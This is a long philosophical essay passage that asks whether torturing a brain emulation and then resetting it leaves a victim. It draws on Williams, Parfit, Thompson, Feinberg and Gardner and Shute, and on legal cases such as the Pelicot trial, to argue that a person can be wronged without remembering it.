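Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gives a reason to doubt that our memories determine which future pains will be ours. It first describes a machine that moves A's memories and character into B's body, and B's into A's. Afterwards, the experimenter will give one of the two people $100,000 and torture the other. A has to choose beforehand, on selfish grounds, which body gets which treatment. If A asks for the money to go to B's body and the experimenter agrees, the person in B's body will remember making that choice and be delighted. This suggests that A goes wherever A's memories go.

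Williams then tells the story differently. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are terrified. He adds that he will first make you forget this announcement, which is no comfort, since people can be tortured unexpectedly. He says that he will also erase all your other memories, then that he will give you false ones, and finally that he will copy the false ones from another living person. Each addition gives you something more to dread and makes the torture no less frightening. Yet all of this also happens to A in the first story, and the second version leaves out only what happens to B.

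Williams laid out the steps in order, from simple amnesia to a full exchange of memories, and found no point at which A should stop being afraid. He also thought it useless to tell A that the middle steps are borderline cases. If one of five people is going to be hurt, each can be somewhat afraid, because it will either be them or not. But nobody knows how to expect a pain when there is no fact about whether it will be theirs. Williams found both versions of the story convincing and said he was not at all clear which choice would be wise.

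The fear depends on the principle that I can be in pain in any future mental state except one, like unconsciousness, that rules out pain altogether. Williams contrasted pain with a fear of heights. If someone tells me that I will be on a mountain tomorrow but will have lost my fear of heights by then, I have less reason to worry. But torture will still hurt even if my character and my beliefs, including those about my past, have changed by then.

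In Williams's story the erasure comes before the torture, but a reset comes after it, so the emulation has its own memories and character the whole time it is in pain. An emulation warned at 8:55 therefore has an even clearer reason to be afraid than Williams's victim.

The doubt about identity now arises after the pain. If someone tells the restored emulation about the hour, it has to decide whether the torture happened to it. Put in the past tense, Williams's principle is that nothing about my present memories rules out my having been in pain. That seems as sound as the original, and Reid would have agreed. It removes one reason for denying that the restored emulation suffered, but it doesn't prove that the emulation did, because I don't remember other people's pain either.

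To follow the order of events in Williams's case, suppose the operator announces at 9:50 that the reset will take place at 10:00 and that the restored emulation will be tortured for another hour at 11:00. If the reset is a kind of amnesia, the emulation already in pain should fear the torture at 11:00 too, since it will lose only an hour's memories, while Williams's victim loses all of them. But Williams's victim keeps the same brain throughout. Someone who thinks the fear is reasonable only because the brain stays the same could regard the torture at 11:00 as happening to another person, and still be horrified by it. Others doubt that the brain is so important. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) disputes Williams's argument in order to resist the view that concern for our own future requires physical continuity.

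### A run started only to suffer

If the sufferer was a separate person, a defender of the no-victim argument can try a different objection. In the deleted-copy variant, the operator starts the copy only to torture it, so without the torture the copy would never have existed. Its life therefore did not go worse than it would have otherwise, and perhaps the operator did not harm it.

This is a form of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. The child she has is glad to be alive, and it cannot say that it would have been better off if she had waited, since it would never have been born. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait.

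The child in Parfit's example could only have had a poor start, but the operator could have started the copy and then left it alone. By 9:01 the copy exists, and every further minute of torture makes its life worse than it would otherwise have been. Even if the operator was never going to start a copy and treat it well, that is a fact about the operator's motives and doesn't change what the copy could have had. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man has offered to pay them for a slave. Once the child is born, they can hardly defend handing it over by saying they would not have had it otherwise.

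Parfit's child also has a life worth living, whereas the copy's life, if it began at 9:00, was entirely torture, and its happy memories are of someone else's life. Some philosophers deny that even this life is worse for the copy than never existing, because there would have been nobody to be better off. They can still hold that the life is bad for the copy, and that causing someone to be in agony harms them whatever the alternative was. This defines harm more broadly than making a life go worse, but the broader definition is natural when the life contains only agony.

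Parfit's response would suit the defender better. He thought that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody, and that this can be enough to make an act wrong. The operator would then be guilty of adding an hour of agony to the world, even if there was no victim. But Parfit meant this response for cases in which nobody could have been better off, and the copy could have been. This defense also doesn't depend on the reset. Suppose the operator tortures the copy for an hour and then lets it live for another fifty good years, remembering everything. If the copy would not have existed without the torture, the non-identity argument applies here too. A defender who relies on that argument has to say that this survivor was not harmed either, even if it has nightmares about the torture.

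The objection has little force in the standard case, because the emulation was already running before 9:00 and would have had an ordinary morning if the operator had saved it and done nothing else. On Lewis's account, too, the sufferer had existed for as long as the emulation had. Only someone who thinks that making a backup creates a new person could say that the sufferer owed its existence to the operator, and even then the sufferer would exist because of the backup, not the torture.

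### Whether the reset is a second injury

Sandberg's phrase "partial death" suggests that the reset itself may have injured someone. He told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity. A restored emulation, however, loses only its memories since the backup.

If we measure the loss this way, it depends on how old the backup is. A reset after ten years would take away friendships, skills and perhaps a marriage, and many people would call it a killing. A reset after one hour of torture takes away little except the memory of the torture. Reid would have rejected the idea of a partial death, because he thought personal identity has no degrees. The idea fits better with Parfit's view, since someone can have more or fewer psychological connections to a later person.

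The emulation at 9:59 might not see its loss as small. It wants the pain to stop, but it may not want a reset. If the operator offered to release it with its memories intact, it might well accept, even if it would have nightmares. On the invented figures used earlier, the rest of its life would then be worth 80 to it, which is 100 minus 20 for the harm of remembering. If the restored emulation is someone else, the reset could be a serious second injury, because it takes all 80 from the one who has just been tortured. If they are the same person, the reset could be a benefit, since it raises the value of the rest of that person's life from 80 to 100.

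Anyone unsure which view of identity is right should therefore be uneasy about the reset, because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Parfit's view gives less reason for unease. Someone with nearly all the same memories, friends and plans carries on after 10:00, and Parfit might think this is most of what the emulation has reason to want from survival. The emulation would still lose whatever it had thought or decided since 9:00, as Parfit lost his decisions on the branch-line.

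LoadBear's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a work of fiction, takes the harsher view of resets. Its narrator is an emulation in 2040 who lets strangers run copies of him on certain conditions, including that nobody may roll a copy back to an earlier state unless that copy has agreed beforehand. LoadBear explains that a copy rolled back all the way to its starting point is "undone", as if it had never run, and that this is much the same as killing it. These comparisons differ, because a copy that never ran can't have been killed. The tortured emulation did run, so killing is the better comparison if the reset ended a person's life.

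LoadBear also recommends that anyone who no longer wants a copy pause it and store its current state, or find someone else who will. The operator could have done this at 10:00 by saving the tortured emulation's state before loading the 9:00 copy. The tortured emulation would then not have been lost for good, and someone could have restarted it and asked it what had happened.

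## Can someone be wronged without knowing or remembering it?

In the standard case the operator doesn't save the tortured emulation's state, so no one will ever complain. To conclude from this that nobody was wronged, we have to assume the memory condition, that an act has a victim only if someone can later remember it. But people often wrong others who never find out, and philosophers and courts have had to explain how.

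### What it is to owe a duty to someone

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Thompson imagines that you kill a woman called Sylvia because she is just ahead of you on the waiting list for law school. Hardly anyone would defend that, and most people think it would also be wrong to kill her for her organs, even to save five patients. Thompson argues that this is because you owe it to Sylvia not to kill her. The duty holds between the two of you, and it limits what you may do to her for any goal, however good.

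Thompson calls duties of this kind "bipolar", because there is a person at each end, and other philosophers call them directed duties. You can act wrongly without breaching such a duty. Suppose someone asks you a question they have no business asking, and you answer with a lie. Thompson thinks you might rightly be ashamed of lying, although you haven't wronged the questioner, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of what you did.

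In the no-victim argument, the emulation has the same role as the questioner, and the operator behaved shamefully but did not wrong it. To refute the argument, one has to show that the operator owed the emulation a duty not to torture it, and didn't just have a duty not to be cruel.

It is hard to say in general what makes a duty one we owe to somebody. Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, says the grounds for attributing relational wrongs remain obscure. Thompson discusses two well-known proposals. According to Joseph Raz, you have a right against me if some aspect of your well-being is a sufficient reason to hold me to a duty. According to H. L. A. Hart, I owe the duty to whoever controls it, which usually means whoever can release me from it or insist that I keep it.

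Both proposals identify the emulation as the one owed the duty. At 9:30 its agony is the obvious reason for the operator to stop. If anyone could release the operator from a duty to stop, the emulation could, but it is instead holding the operator to that duty. A defender might reply that only people's interests in their later lives can give rise to duties, but that would again exclude the prisoner whom the jailer tortured and then killed.

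Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) connects directed duties with harm. Feinberg thought the criminal law should mainly address acts that both set back someone's interests and violate that person's rights. A rival who opens a better bakery across the road sets back the old baker's interests without violating any rights, but a rival who burns down the old bakery does both. Feinberg counted the absence of "absorbing pain and suffering" among everyone's basic interests. By this standard, the operator set back one of the emulation's basic interests, and if the emulation has any rights, it presumably has a right not to be tortured.

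### Wrongs that leave no sign

In his essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it. He imagines a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. The man never finds out, and he is as happy as he would have been with loyal friends. Nagel thinks the betrayal is still a misfortune for him. On the natural view, he says, discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because being betrayed is already bad, whether or not they discover it.

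Nagel concludes that how well someone's life goes depends partly on their relations to other people and the world, not only on what they feel. A hedonist will reject this claim about harm but can still agree that the friends wronged the man, since people can have a duty to be loyal to someone even if disloyalty wouldn't make that person's life worse.

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example in which it is even harder to find any harm. An intruder lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets and wears a hairnet. When you come home, everything is as you left it, and you never learn that he was there. He had no right to do this, even though it left you no worse off.

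Ripstein uses cases like this against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a principle based on each person's sovereignty over their own affairs. The intruder wrongs you by using your home for a purpose you didn't choose. In *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, Ripstein (2011) draws on Kant to describe a wrong as a single transaction in which one person interferes with another's freedom, rather than two separate facts, one about the wrongdoer's bad conduct and one about something that happened to the victim.

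The no-victim argument treats the torture as two separate facts in this way. On that view, the operator is to blame for the cruelty, but the emulation's hour of pain can be set aside because its effects are gone. If Ripstein is right, we can't describe what the operator did wrong without mentioning the emulation that was tortured.

This account may favour an operator who owns the computer. If the napping intruder's offence was to use someone else's property, the operator can reply that the torture took place on their own machine. Ripstein's later work bases the duties that others owe you on your authority over your body and your property, and an emulation may have neither in the ordinary sense. In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, the legal philosopher John Gardner wonders whether people's relation to their limbs or their flats is really like a state's relation to its territory. He thinks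 that owners' authority over their property needs a further justification, such as that letting owners decide leads to less waste and cruelty overall. Such a justification could hardly support an owner's right to torture someone running on the owner's computer.

### Gardner and Shute's undiscovered rape

Gardner and Shute (2000), in *The Wrongness of Rape*, describe a case in which a man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs. He leaves no injury, tells nobody and is killed by a bus as he leaves her house. She never finds out, and her life goes on as before.

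Gardner and Shute hold that he has wronged her seriously but hasn't harmed her. They count something as a harm only if it makes a person's prospects worse, so they would say that even intense pain under a competent dentist's drill is harmless. By that definition, the hour of torture doesn't harm a restored emulation either, because its prospects are the same at 10:01 as they were at 9:00. A defender of the no-victim argument could adopt this definition but would gain little, because Gardner and Shute use it and still find a victim.

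Their main argument concerns women who do find out that they were raped. Such a woman may feel humiliated and violated, and her life may be much worse as a result. But if her reaction were the only thing wrong with the rape, she would have had nothing to react to, and her distress would be irrational. Her feelings make sense only if the man had already wronged her. In that case, a woman who never finds out has also been wronged, because the same thing was done to her.

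Gardner and Shute reject the idea that rape is wrong because each of us owns our own body. They compare rape with the case of an estate agent who takes forgotten clothes from a client's attic and gives them to a charity shop. The agent acts wrongly because property works better for everyone when people leave each other's things alone, even things the owner has no use for. A person's body is different because it is part of the person. Useful things have value because they are useful to people, so people must have some other kind of value. A rapist treats a person as though she were only there for him to use.

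The same reasoning applies if the operator objects that they own the computer. An emulation does not own its running mind, and nobody else could own that mind and use it as they liked. The operator's ownership of the hardware matters about as much to whether the emulation was wronged as a hospital's ownership of a bed matters when someone assaults the patient in it.

"Use" describes what the company did to Emma, the emulation it frightened in order to train her, better than it describes what a sadist does. A sadist wants a victim who feels everything, and so doesn't treat the victim as a mere thing. Gardner and Shute accept that torture may be wrong for other reasons. Their case is relevant to the reset because it shows that an act can wrong someone who never learns of it, even if their explanation of why is mistaken.

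Freedman (2021), in *Rethinking the Wrong of Rape*, objects that no rape of this kind would be harmless. The brain has a system for detecting threats that works without awareness, and Freedman argues that smells, sounds and touch can set it off even in an unconscious person. In one study of 29 survivors of drug-assisted rape who reported extensive amnesia, those who remembered less did not have significantly less post-traumatic stress. In another study, a survivor kept feeling hair on her face and was overwhelmed by a particular smell, although she had no other conscious memory of the assault. Freedman concludes that rape inevitably does lasting damage to this system, and that this damage is what makes rape wrong.

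The studies don't show that such damage is inevitable. They could include only people who knew or suspected they had been raped, so they are not evidence about victims who never suspected. But they are a good reason not to assume that a real victim who remembers nothing is unharmed. That assumption is safe for the emulation, because a reset removes this kind of damage too.

Freedman's account would help the no-victim argument if every wrong consisted in lasting damage. But Freedman also considers someone in a permanent coma, whose brain probably cannot register a threat. Freedman suggests that penetrating this person might not count as rape but would still be a "harmless wronging".

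### Must a wrong affect what someone experiences?

Some people will not be persuaded by these examples, because they think nothing can wrong someone unless it affects that person's experience. On this view, Nagel's man has a perfectly good life and the householder has nothing to complain about. Our horror at such cases may just be a habit, formed because people usually discover betrayals and intrusions and are made miserable by them.

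This objection has some force against Nagel. The man might be miserable on discovering the betrayal because he no longer has anyone to trust, a loss he suffers only when he finds out. His resentment is harder to explain this way. He would resent the ridicule itself, including jokes his friends made years before he heard about them. Thompson notes that resentment and grudges, like duties, hold between one person and another. If the man is right to resent the jokes, and not just to be sorry that he heard about them, his friends wronged him when they made them.

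We can judge the reset without settling whether only experience matters. Someone who thinks it does, as hedonists do, has to count the hour of agony, and someone who thinks that rights matter too has a further reason to say that the operator wronged the emulation. Someone who denies that there was a victim needs the narrower claim that an act wrongs a person only if it affects what they experience *later*. If experience is what matters, it is hard to see why the experience of being tortured shouldn't count.

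The reset is an easier case than the others in this respect, because the emulation knew what the operator was doing and objected while it was happening. The householder was out, and the woman in Gardner and Shute's example was unconscious, so anyone who thinks they were wronged has to explain how one person can wrong another who feels nothing.

### Victims who remember nothing in court

For almost ten years, Dominique Pelicot secretly sedated his wife, Gisèle, at their home in the south of France and invited men he had met online to rape her while she was unconscious. She knew nothing about it, but she had gaps in her memory and feared that she was developing Alzheimer's disease. In 2020 a security guard caught her husband filming up women's skirts in a supermarket, and when the police searched his devices they found thousands of photographs and videos of the assaults. She learned of the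 rapes when officers showed her some of the pictures.

In December 2024 a court in Avignon convicted Dominique Pelicot and 50 other men, most of them of raping Gisèle Pelicot. He received 20 years in prison, the maximum sentence. Several men appealed, but all except Husamettin Dogan withdrew. In October 2025 a court in Nîmes convicted him again and increased his sentence from nine years to ten.

Gisèle Pelicot will never remember the assaults, but nobody needed her to remember them to decide that she had been assaulted. Some of the men said they had thought that she was pretending to be asleep, or that her husband's permission was enough, but these were claims about consent, not about her memory. Taken literally, the memory condition implies that she was not a victim of any of the assaults.

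A defender could accept all of these convictions and still say that there was no victim. As Thompson points out, a verdict of "guilty" describes only the defendant, and the criminal law also protects rare birds and old buildings, which nobody can wrong. But the French court also admitted Gisèle Pelicot as a civil party, a status that lets someone claim compensation for what a crime has done to them. Even so, her case doesn't fully separate the wrong from its later effects, because she was ill for years and then had to live with what she had learned. The philosopher Heyes writes that this kind of assault can make it impossible to find rest in sleep.

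Civil law in Britain and the United States separates the two more clearly. A householder can sue a trespasser without proving any damage. According to the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, so can someone who was kissed while asleep, even if the kiss neither woke nor hurt them. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), the House of Lords said that a person can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it, although the damages would normally be tiny because the prisoner lost so little. Legal duties are not always moral ones, as Thompson insists, so these rules don't settle the moral question by themselves. But they show that lawyers with no interest in brain emulation have long found it natural to say that one person can wrong another who is unaware of it.

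In a Toronto case, memory mattered a great deal, but only as evidence. In 2013 a judge convicted an anaesthetist, George Doodnaught, of sexually assaulting 21 sedated women during surgery. The women had been too drowsy to resist, but they remembered enough to testify. The defence argued that the sedatives had made them hallucinate. The judge didn't believe that so many patients could have had such similar hallucinations about one doctor.

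Suppose Doodnaught had given another patient a slightly larger dose of sedative before assaulting her, so that she remembered nothing. The prosecutors might never have heard of her, and could not have proved the assault if they had. But he would still have wronged her. Otherwise, a doctor could avoid wronging a patient he assaulted by giving her a drug that made her forget it.

### When nobody survives to find out

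Gisèle Pelicot was able to learn the truth, sit in court with the men who had raped her, and say that they had done it to her. Someone who holds that a victim must remember the harm might therefore drop that requirement and say instead that a victim must be able to find out about it later.

It is not clear what "could" means here. It can't mean that some evidence must survive, because destroying the proof of a rape doesn't undo it. Dominique Pelicot would still have had a victim if he had deleted his videos in time and said nothing. If "could" means only that the person is still alive to hear the truth, then the woman in Gardner and Shute's example could find out, even though nobody is left who could tell her. The restored emulation could too, if it is the same mind that suffered.

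If the sufferer stopped existing at 10:00, no victim would be left to find out about the torture. The victim would be like someone who has died, and philosophers disagree about whether we can harm the dead. Suppose a biographer publishes a dead woman's love letters, which she had asked her family to burn. Ernest Partridge argued that this cannot harm her, because the dead have no interests left. Feinberg thought that it harms the woman as she was when she was alive and wanted the letters kept private, with the biographer later making it true that her wish would fail.

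Whichever side is right, this dispute doesn't support the no-victim argument, because the operator tortured the emulation while it existed, whereas the biographer acts after the woman has died. The emulation is more like people who were wronged and then died, or who died of the wrong itself, like Thompson's Sylvia.

English law once had a rule that a claim for personal injury ended when the injured person died. Parliament abolished most of the rule in 1934. People understandably thought it unfair, because it let a wrongdoer escape a valid claim just because the injured person had died. If people could be wronged only if they survived to complain, the injured person would never have had a valid claim for the wrongdoer to escape.

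The table sets the reset beside the other cases.

| Who | Aware of it at the time | Remembers it later | Still exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's betrayed man | No | No | Yes |
| Ripstein's householder | No | No | Yes |
| The woman in Gardner and Shute's case | No | No | Yes |
| Gisèle Pelicot | No | No | Yes |
| A prisoner tortured and then killed | Yes | No | No |
| The emulation, if it survives the reset | Yes | No | Yes |
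| The emulation, if the reset ends its life | Yes | No | No |

The emulation was a victim whether or not it survives the reset. If it survives, it is in the same position as Gisèle Pelicot before the police found the videos, except that it was conscious while it was being harmed. If the reset ends its life, it is in the same position as the prisoner.

A defender might answer that the prisoner's death leaves behind a body and perhaps a grieving family, whereas the reset leaves a contented emulation that carries on with its morning. But Nagel's man and the householder are contented too. If the reset ended the sufferer's life, the emulation that carries on is someone else, and its contentment doesn't cancel the sufferer's complaint, just as a surviving twin's contentment wouldn't cancel a dead twin's.

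The memory condition probably seems plausible because people easily confuse having a complaint with making one. Making a complaint requires knowing what happened and being able to say so. A nurse who slaps a baby has wronged the baby, even though the baby can't do either, then or later. Unlike the baby, the emulation did complain, at 9:30, to the only person who could hear it.

The memory condition is therefore false. It wrongly excludes people who were unconscious, people who have died and babies, and any version revised to include them also includes the emulation.

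## Could the wrongdoer be guilty if there were no victim?

Even if the memory condition is true and a complete reset means that nobody was wronged, the no-victim argument still implies that the operator is guilty. The umbrella thief was guilty of trying to steal, but it is harder to say what the operator was guilty of.

### Attempt, cruelty and recklessness

People can deserve blame for an attempt that fails. A gunman who fires at a sleeping man and hits the pillow is to blame for trying to kill him. But if the operator was trying to cause agony, the attempt succeeded. Anyone who wants to blame the operator for a failed attempt has to say that the operator was trying to wrong someone and that the reset prevented it. This doesn't fit an operator who planned the reset from the start. If resets remove victims, that operator wasn't trying to create one, just as a film director who has a stuntman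 jump onto an airbag isn't trying to kill him.

Another difficulty is that people can cause the same suffering with very different aims. Cabezas (2020), in *Does Victimless Damage Exist?*, considers the view that an act is damaging because of what the agent intends, whatever happens to anyone else. One of Cabezas's objections is that the agent may not intend any hurt, as when someone reads a friend's diary to learn from the friend's good qualities. Similarly, the staff who frightened Emma to train thoughts out of her only wanted a more obedient worker, whereas a sadist wants the emulation to be in pain. If guilt depended on wanting someone to suffer, the staff would not be guilty.

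Perhaps the operator is guilty of being cruel. Kant thought that criminals should suffer in proportion to their "inner wickedness", as Jeffrie Murphy notes in *Legal Moralism and Liberalism* (1995), and a person can be wicked without having a victim. A participant in *If you can't remember it then it didn't matter?* similarly wrote that "it is my wrong to become a torturer". But the same participant called the victim's pain the basis of the immorality.

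Judging the torture only by its effect on the operator's character gives strange results. *Simulated Killing*, a chapter in an ethics textbook for schools, describes a hypothetical prison warden who gives child killers virtual-reality headsets so that they can act out their fantasies. The prisoners become calm and helpful. According to the chapter, followers of Kant or Aristotle would object to playing a killer only if it made the player a worse person. Similarly, torturing the emulation for an hour every morning might make the operator kinder to everyone else for the rest of the day. If only the effect on the operator's character mattered, we should then encourage the torture.

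A defender can reply that the operator is to blame for the cruelty the torture shows, not for any cruelty it produces. But someone who longs to torture an emulation and never gets the chance may be just as cruel. Most of us would still blame the operator more, and a difference in character can't explain why if they are equally cruel.

The operator may also have been reckless. The disk holding the 9:00 state could have been faulty, and then the emulation would have kept its memories of the torture. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers even when they get home without hitting anyone, although Cabezas thinks drunk driving does have a victim, society. But this charge becomes weaker as the equipment improves. Suppose that one reset in a million fails, and that an engineer runs a painless test with the same chance of leaving an emulation with false memories of an hour's torture. If the operator's only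 fault was to risk leaving the emulation with such memories, then the painless test was as bad as the torture, which nobody would accept.

The operator takes a moral risk as well as a technical one. An operator who is 90 percent sure that resets remove victims still accepts a 10 percent chance of torturing a victim for an hour, which only an extraordinary reason could justify. I think this is the most serious charge so far, because it holds even if the memory condition turns out to be true. But the gamble is serious only because the emulation might be a victim. If everyone knew for certain that it was not one, this charge would give no reason to think the torture wrong.

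### The emulation and the puppet

*Simulated Killing* also presents a thought experiment about lifelike robots that bleed, beg for mercy, and can be "killed", reset and killed again. Suppose that a second operator has a similar program, a puppet that pleads and screams convincingly but feels nothing. The second operator wrongly believes that it is conscious, on evidence as good as the first operator has about the emulation. Both operators torture their programs from 9:00 to 10:00 with the same motives, then reset them and destroy the records.

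Both operators meant to cause agony, both were cruel, and as far as they knew, both took the same risks. If the torture of the emulation had no victim, and only these facts about the operators counted, the two acts would be equally bad.

Many people will agree that the two operators are equally to blame, just as they might blame a gunman who misses as much as one who hits. But that judgment does not support the no-victim argument, because a man who has been shot is still a victim even if the gunman who missed was equally wicked.

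It is harder to judge the acts themselves equally bad. Suppose a colleague who knows the truth about both programs arrives at 9:05 and can stop only one operator. She should stop the one who is torturing the emulation. Tossing a coin, or choosing the puppet's room because it was nearer, would be a serious mistake. The motives, beliefs, risks and resets are the same in both rooms, so the only difference that could matter is that somebody is suffering in one of them. Anyone who judges torturing the emulation to be the worse act therefore has to accept that suffering counts even when a reset will erase it.

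A LessWrong post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, lists five scenarios that move gradually away from a case like this. In the first, someone tortures a man and then restores his mind and body to their earlier state. In later scenarios, a simulation of his brain replaces the man, and then each step of the simulation is stored on a disk. The author is fairly sure that the first scenario is wrong and the last is innocuous, but cannot find a clear dividing line among the ones in between. Restoring the man did not make the first scenario innocuous. I suspect the later ones are more puzzling because it becomes less clear that anyone is in pain.

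The comparison doesn't yet prove that the emulation was a victim. A defender can agree that something terrible happened in the first room and not in the second, but deny that it wronged anybody.

### An evil that belongs to nobody

In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last volume of the work that began with *Harm to Others*, Feinberg discussed "free-floating" evils, his term for bad things that set back nobody's interests and so give nobody a grievance. Someone who crushes a wild flower in a forest for no reason may have caused a small evil of this kind.

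An hour of agony fits this category poorly. We can explain why crushing the flower is bad without mentioning anyone for whom it is bad, but pain always belongs to someone. We usually want to relieve it for that person's sake, as the nurse does when she gives her only dose of morphine to the patient in agony. Feinberg would have had particular trouble calling the agony free-floating, since he counted the absence of absorbing pain among everyone's basic interests.

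The literature on damage without a victim also deals mostly with people who never feel the damage. Cabezas sorts the cases into three groups. In one, the person is already dead, as when someone publishes a dead person's secret love letters. In another, biotechnology has shaped a creature from the beginning. Scientists have engineered rabbits that glow, for example, but no individual rabbit was ever ordinary, so none has lost anything. The third group is named after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero does not know that his whole life is a television programme. In all three groups, an onlooker may think "if only they had known".

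At 9:30 the emulation knows what is happening to it. Cabezas describes a victim, in the fuller of two senses, as a being with moral status who suffers the damage and is to some degree aware of it. The emulation meets this description during the hour. From 10:00 onwards it is in Truman's position, except that it was fully aware of what was happening during the hour it now doesn't know about.

If the torture were a free-floating evil, that would matter to the law. Feinberg defended the liberal view that the state may criminalise conduct only to prevent harm or offence to other people. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought that immorality could also be a reason to criminalise conduct. He argued that liberals were inconsistent, because they let judges punish the more wicked of two offenders more severely.

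Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, replied that a practice can have fair rules about blame without existing to improve anyone's morals. Football referees punish deliberate fouls more heavily than accidental ones, though football does not exist to make people good. His legal example was two planned killings, one to release a suffering old man who had asked for death and the other from malice or greed. Both are murder, but it would be unfair to punish them equally.

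In this example, the killers' motives affect how much blame each deserves, but they do not substitute for the killing. If the reset removed the victim and left no harm to anyone, a liberal like Feinberg would have no crime to charge the operator with, however wicked the operator was.

Devlin could still have supported making the torture a crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he thought people's freedom should not protect cruelty to animals. But cruelty to animals is hardly a victimless evil, because the animals suffer.

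### Simulated wrongdoing

Video games are a better test of whether someone can be blamed when there is no victim, because the characters feel nothing. The philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out that most people think it is fine to murder a character in a game but wrong to molest a virtual child. Neither act hurts anyone, and it is hard to find a difference that justifies judging them differently. Luck called this problem the gamer's dilemma.

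In *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, Tillson (2018) answers that both are wrong, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. On this account, virtual murder seems innocent because we have been used to simulated violence since childhood. Tillson rejects the idea that players wrong only themselves by damaging their own moral character, and gives the example of a brilliant programmer at school who builds detailed models of his classmates and simulates doing terrible things to them. Tillson thinks he has wronged them by showing them disrespect, even if they never find out, and that this, rather than any harm to himself, is why they should be angry.

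Tillson then changes the example so that the programmer models strangers instead of classmates, and then imaginary members of real groups, such as children or homeless people. If that is still disrespectful to the real members of those groups, Tillson argues, simulated violence against imaginary people is disrespectful to humanity in general. Tillson concludes that there is something wrong with killing zombies in a game, and even with killing enemy soldiers in a game about a just war.

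Few players will accept the argument when it extends to zombies. It is most convincing at the start, where real classmates would be angry, and becomes less convincing as the examples stop involving them. Even at the end, Tillson explains the wrong by identifying actual people whom the player disrespects, so the argument offers little help in explaining a wrong done to nobody.

Mulert (2026) applies a version of Tillson's view to sex robots designed for simulated rape, and holds that using them is wrong because it disrespects real people, especially those who have suffered sexual violence. Role-play between consenting adults can be permissible, even if the scene is the same, because the partners negotiate limits, which a person cannot do with a robot, and can stop at any time. Their arrangement affirms the consent they pretend to violate.

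Mulert assumes throughout that the robots are not conscious. If they were, Mulert says, these encounters would no longer be simulations and could harm the robots directly. By this standard, only the second operator was simulating torture, and did so without knowing it. That operator deserves far more blame than someone playing a game, who knows that nobody is in pain. The second operator's case is the clearest example of serious guilt without a victim, and the guilt is serious because the operator believed that someone was suffering.

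### A torturer who believes the argument

Suppose an engineer who needs to know how emulations respond to extreme pain has read the no-victim argument and finds it convincing. She takes no pleasure in her work, checks each backup twice to keep the technical risk tiny, and would never hurt anyone who might remember it. She is not trying to wrong anybody, so if guilt depends only on motive, she escapes most of it. The more people the argument persuaded, the fewer guilty torturers there would be, even though the torturer's guilt is part of the argument.

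On the defender's view, the engineer is correct that her emulations are not victims, so we could hardly blame her for not believing that she was wronging them. We do not excuse every slave owner who sincerely believed that slavery was right, but the slave owners were mistaken. We could still blame the engineer for being too sure that her emulations were not victims, given what was at stake.

If the engineer is instead to blame for causing suffering, her opinion about whether there are victims does not excuse her. But she can be to blame for that only if someone suffered. The defender seems to have to choose between saying that she is not to blame and admitting that her emulations have a legitimate complaint.

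The best reply is that someone can suffer without being a victim. On several moral views, an act can be wrong without anyone having a complaint. Utilitarians, who think we should bring about as much well-being as possible, object to torture because it adds suffering to the world. Cabezas describes a duty-based approach that locates the wrong in the agent's failure rather than in what the recipient went through. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we care about harming people because it "breaches our moral obligations". On any of these views, the engineer can be guilty because she knowingly caused agony without a good enough reason. She doesn't have to hate anyone or believe that she is wronging them, because going ahead despite their agony is callous enough.

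This seems a good account of why she is to blame, and it also explains why the colleague should go to the emulation's room first. But the reset plays no special role in it. A utilitarian's objection to an hour of agony is the same whether or not the sufferer will remember it. If that objection implies that there is no victim, then ordinary torture has no victim either. But if ordinary torture has a victim because the torturer owes it to the sufferer to stop, the defender still has to explain why an operator who plans a reset doesn't owe the emulation the same thing at 9:30.

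The following case also gives us reason to doubt that only the amount of suffering matters. Suppose the operator can prevent a rival from torturing two emulations for an hour each, but only by torturing a third for an hour. All three will be reset. If only the amount of suffering mattered, the operator ought to torture the third. Some utilitarians would accept this, as they accept similar conclusions about people who keep their memories. Anyone who hesitates probably thinks the operator owes something to the third emulation in particular.

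### Whether the erasure is a second wrong or a mercy

The operator made the mind suffer for an hour and then erased its memory of that hour. A participant in *If you can't remember it then it didn't matter?* observed that even an act nobody remembers has consequences, including the loss of someone's memory of it. That loss could be a further injury or a kindness.

The argument for calling the reset an injury is that it took away every means the emulation had of responding to the torture. The emulation can no longer accuse the operator, ask for help, or decide whether to forgive. It may even go on trusting the operator. Cabezas discusses the argument that keeping people unaware of what someone has done to them makes them victims twice. A defender of the no-victim argument can't easily agree, because on that view the reset that concealed the first wrong also removed it.

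On the other side, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Does it matter if you don't remember?* would rather have had their ears pierced as a baby than have faced the pain later. The commenter thought that if most adults in a culture want such a procedure, it is kinder to get the pain over with and let the child forget it. *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk* makes a similar proposal for AI systems that might be conscious. It argues that past experiences can affect such a system only through its memory, so blocking or regularly resetting the memory could reduce any suffering those experiences cause.

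Resetting an emulation could spare it the misery of remembering, but not the misery of the experience itself. Anyone who defends the operator's reset as merciful also has to admit that the emulation had been through something it needed relief from.

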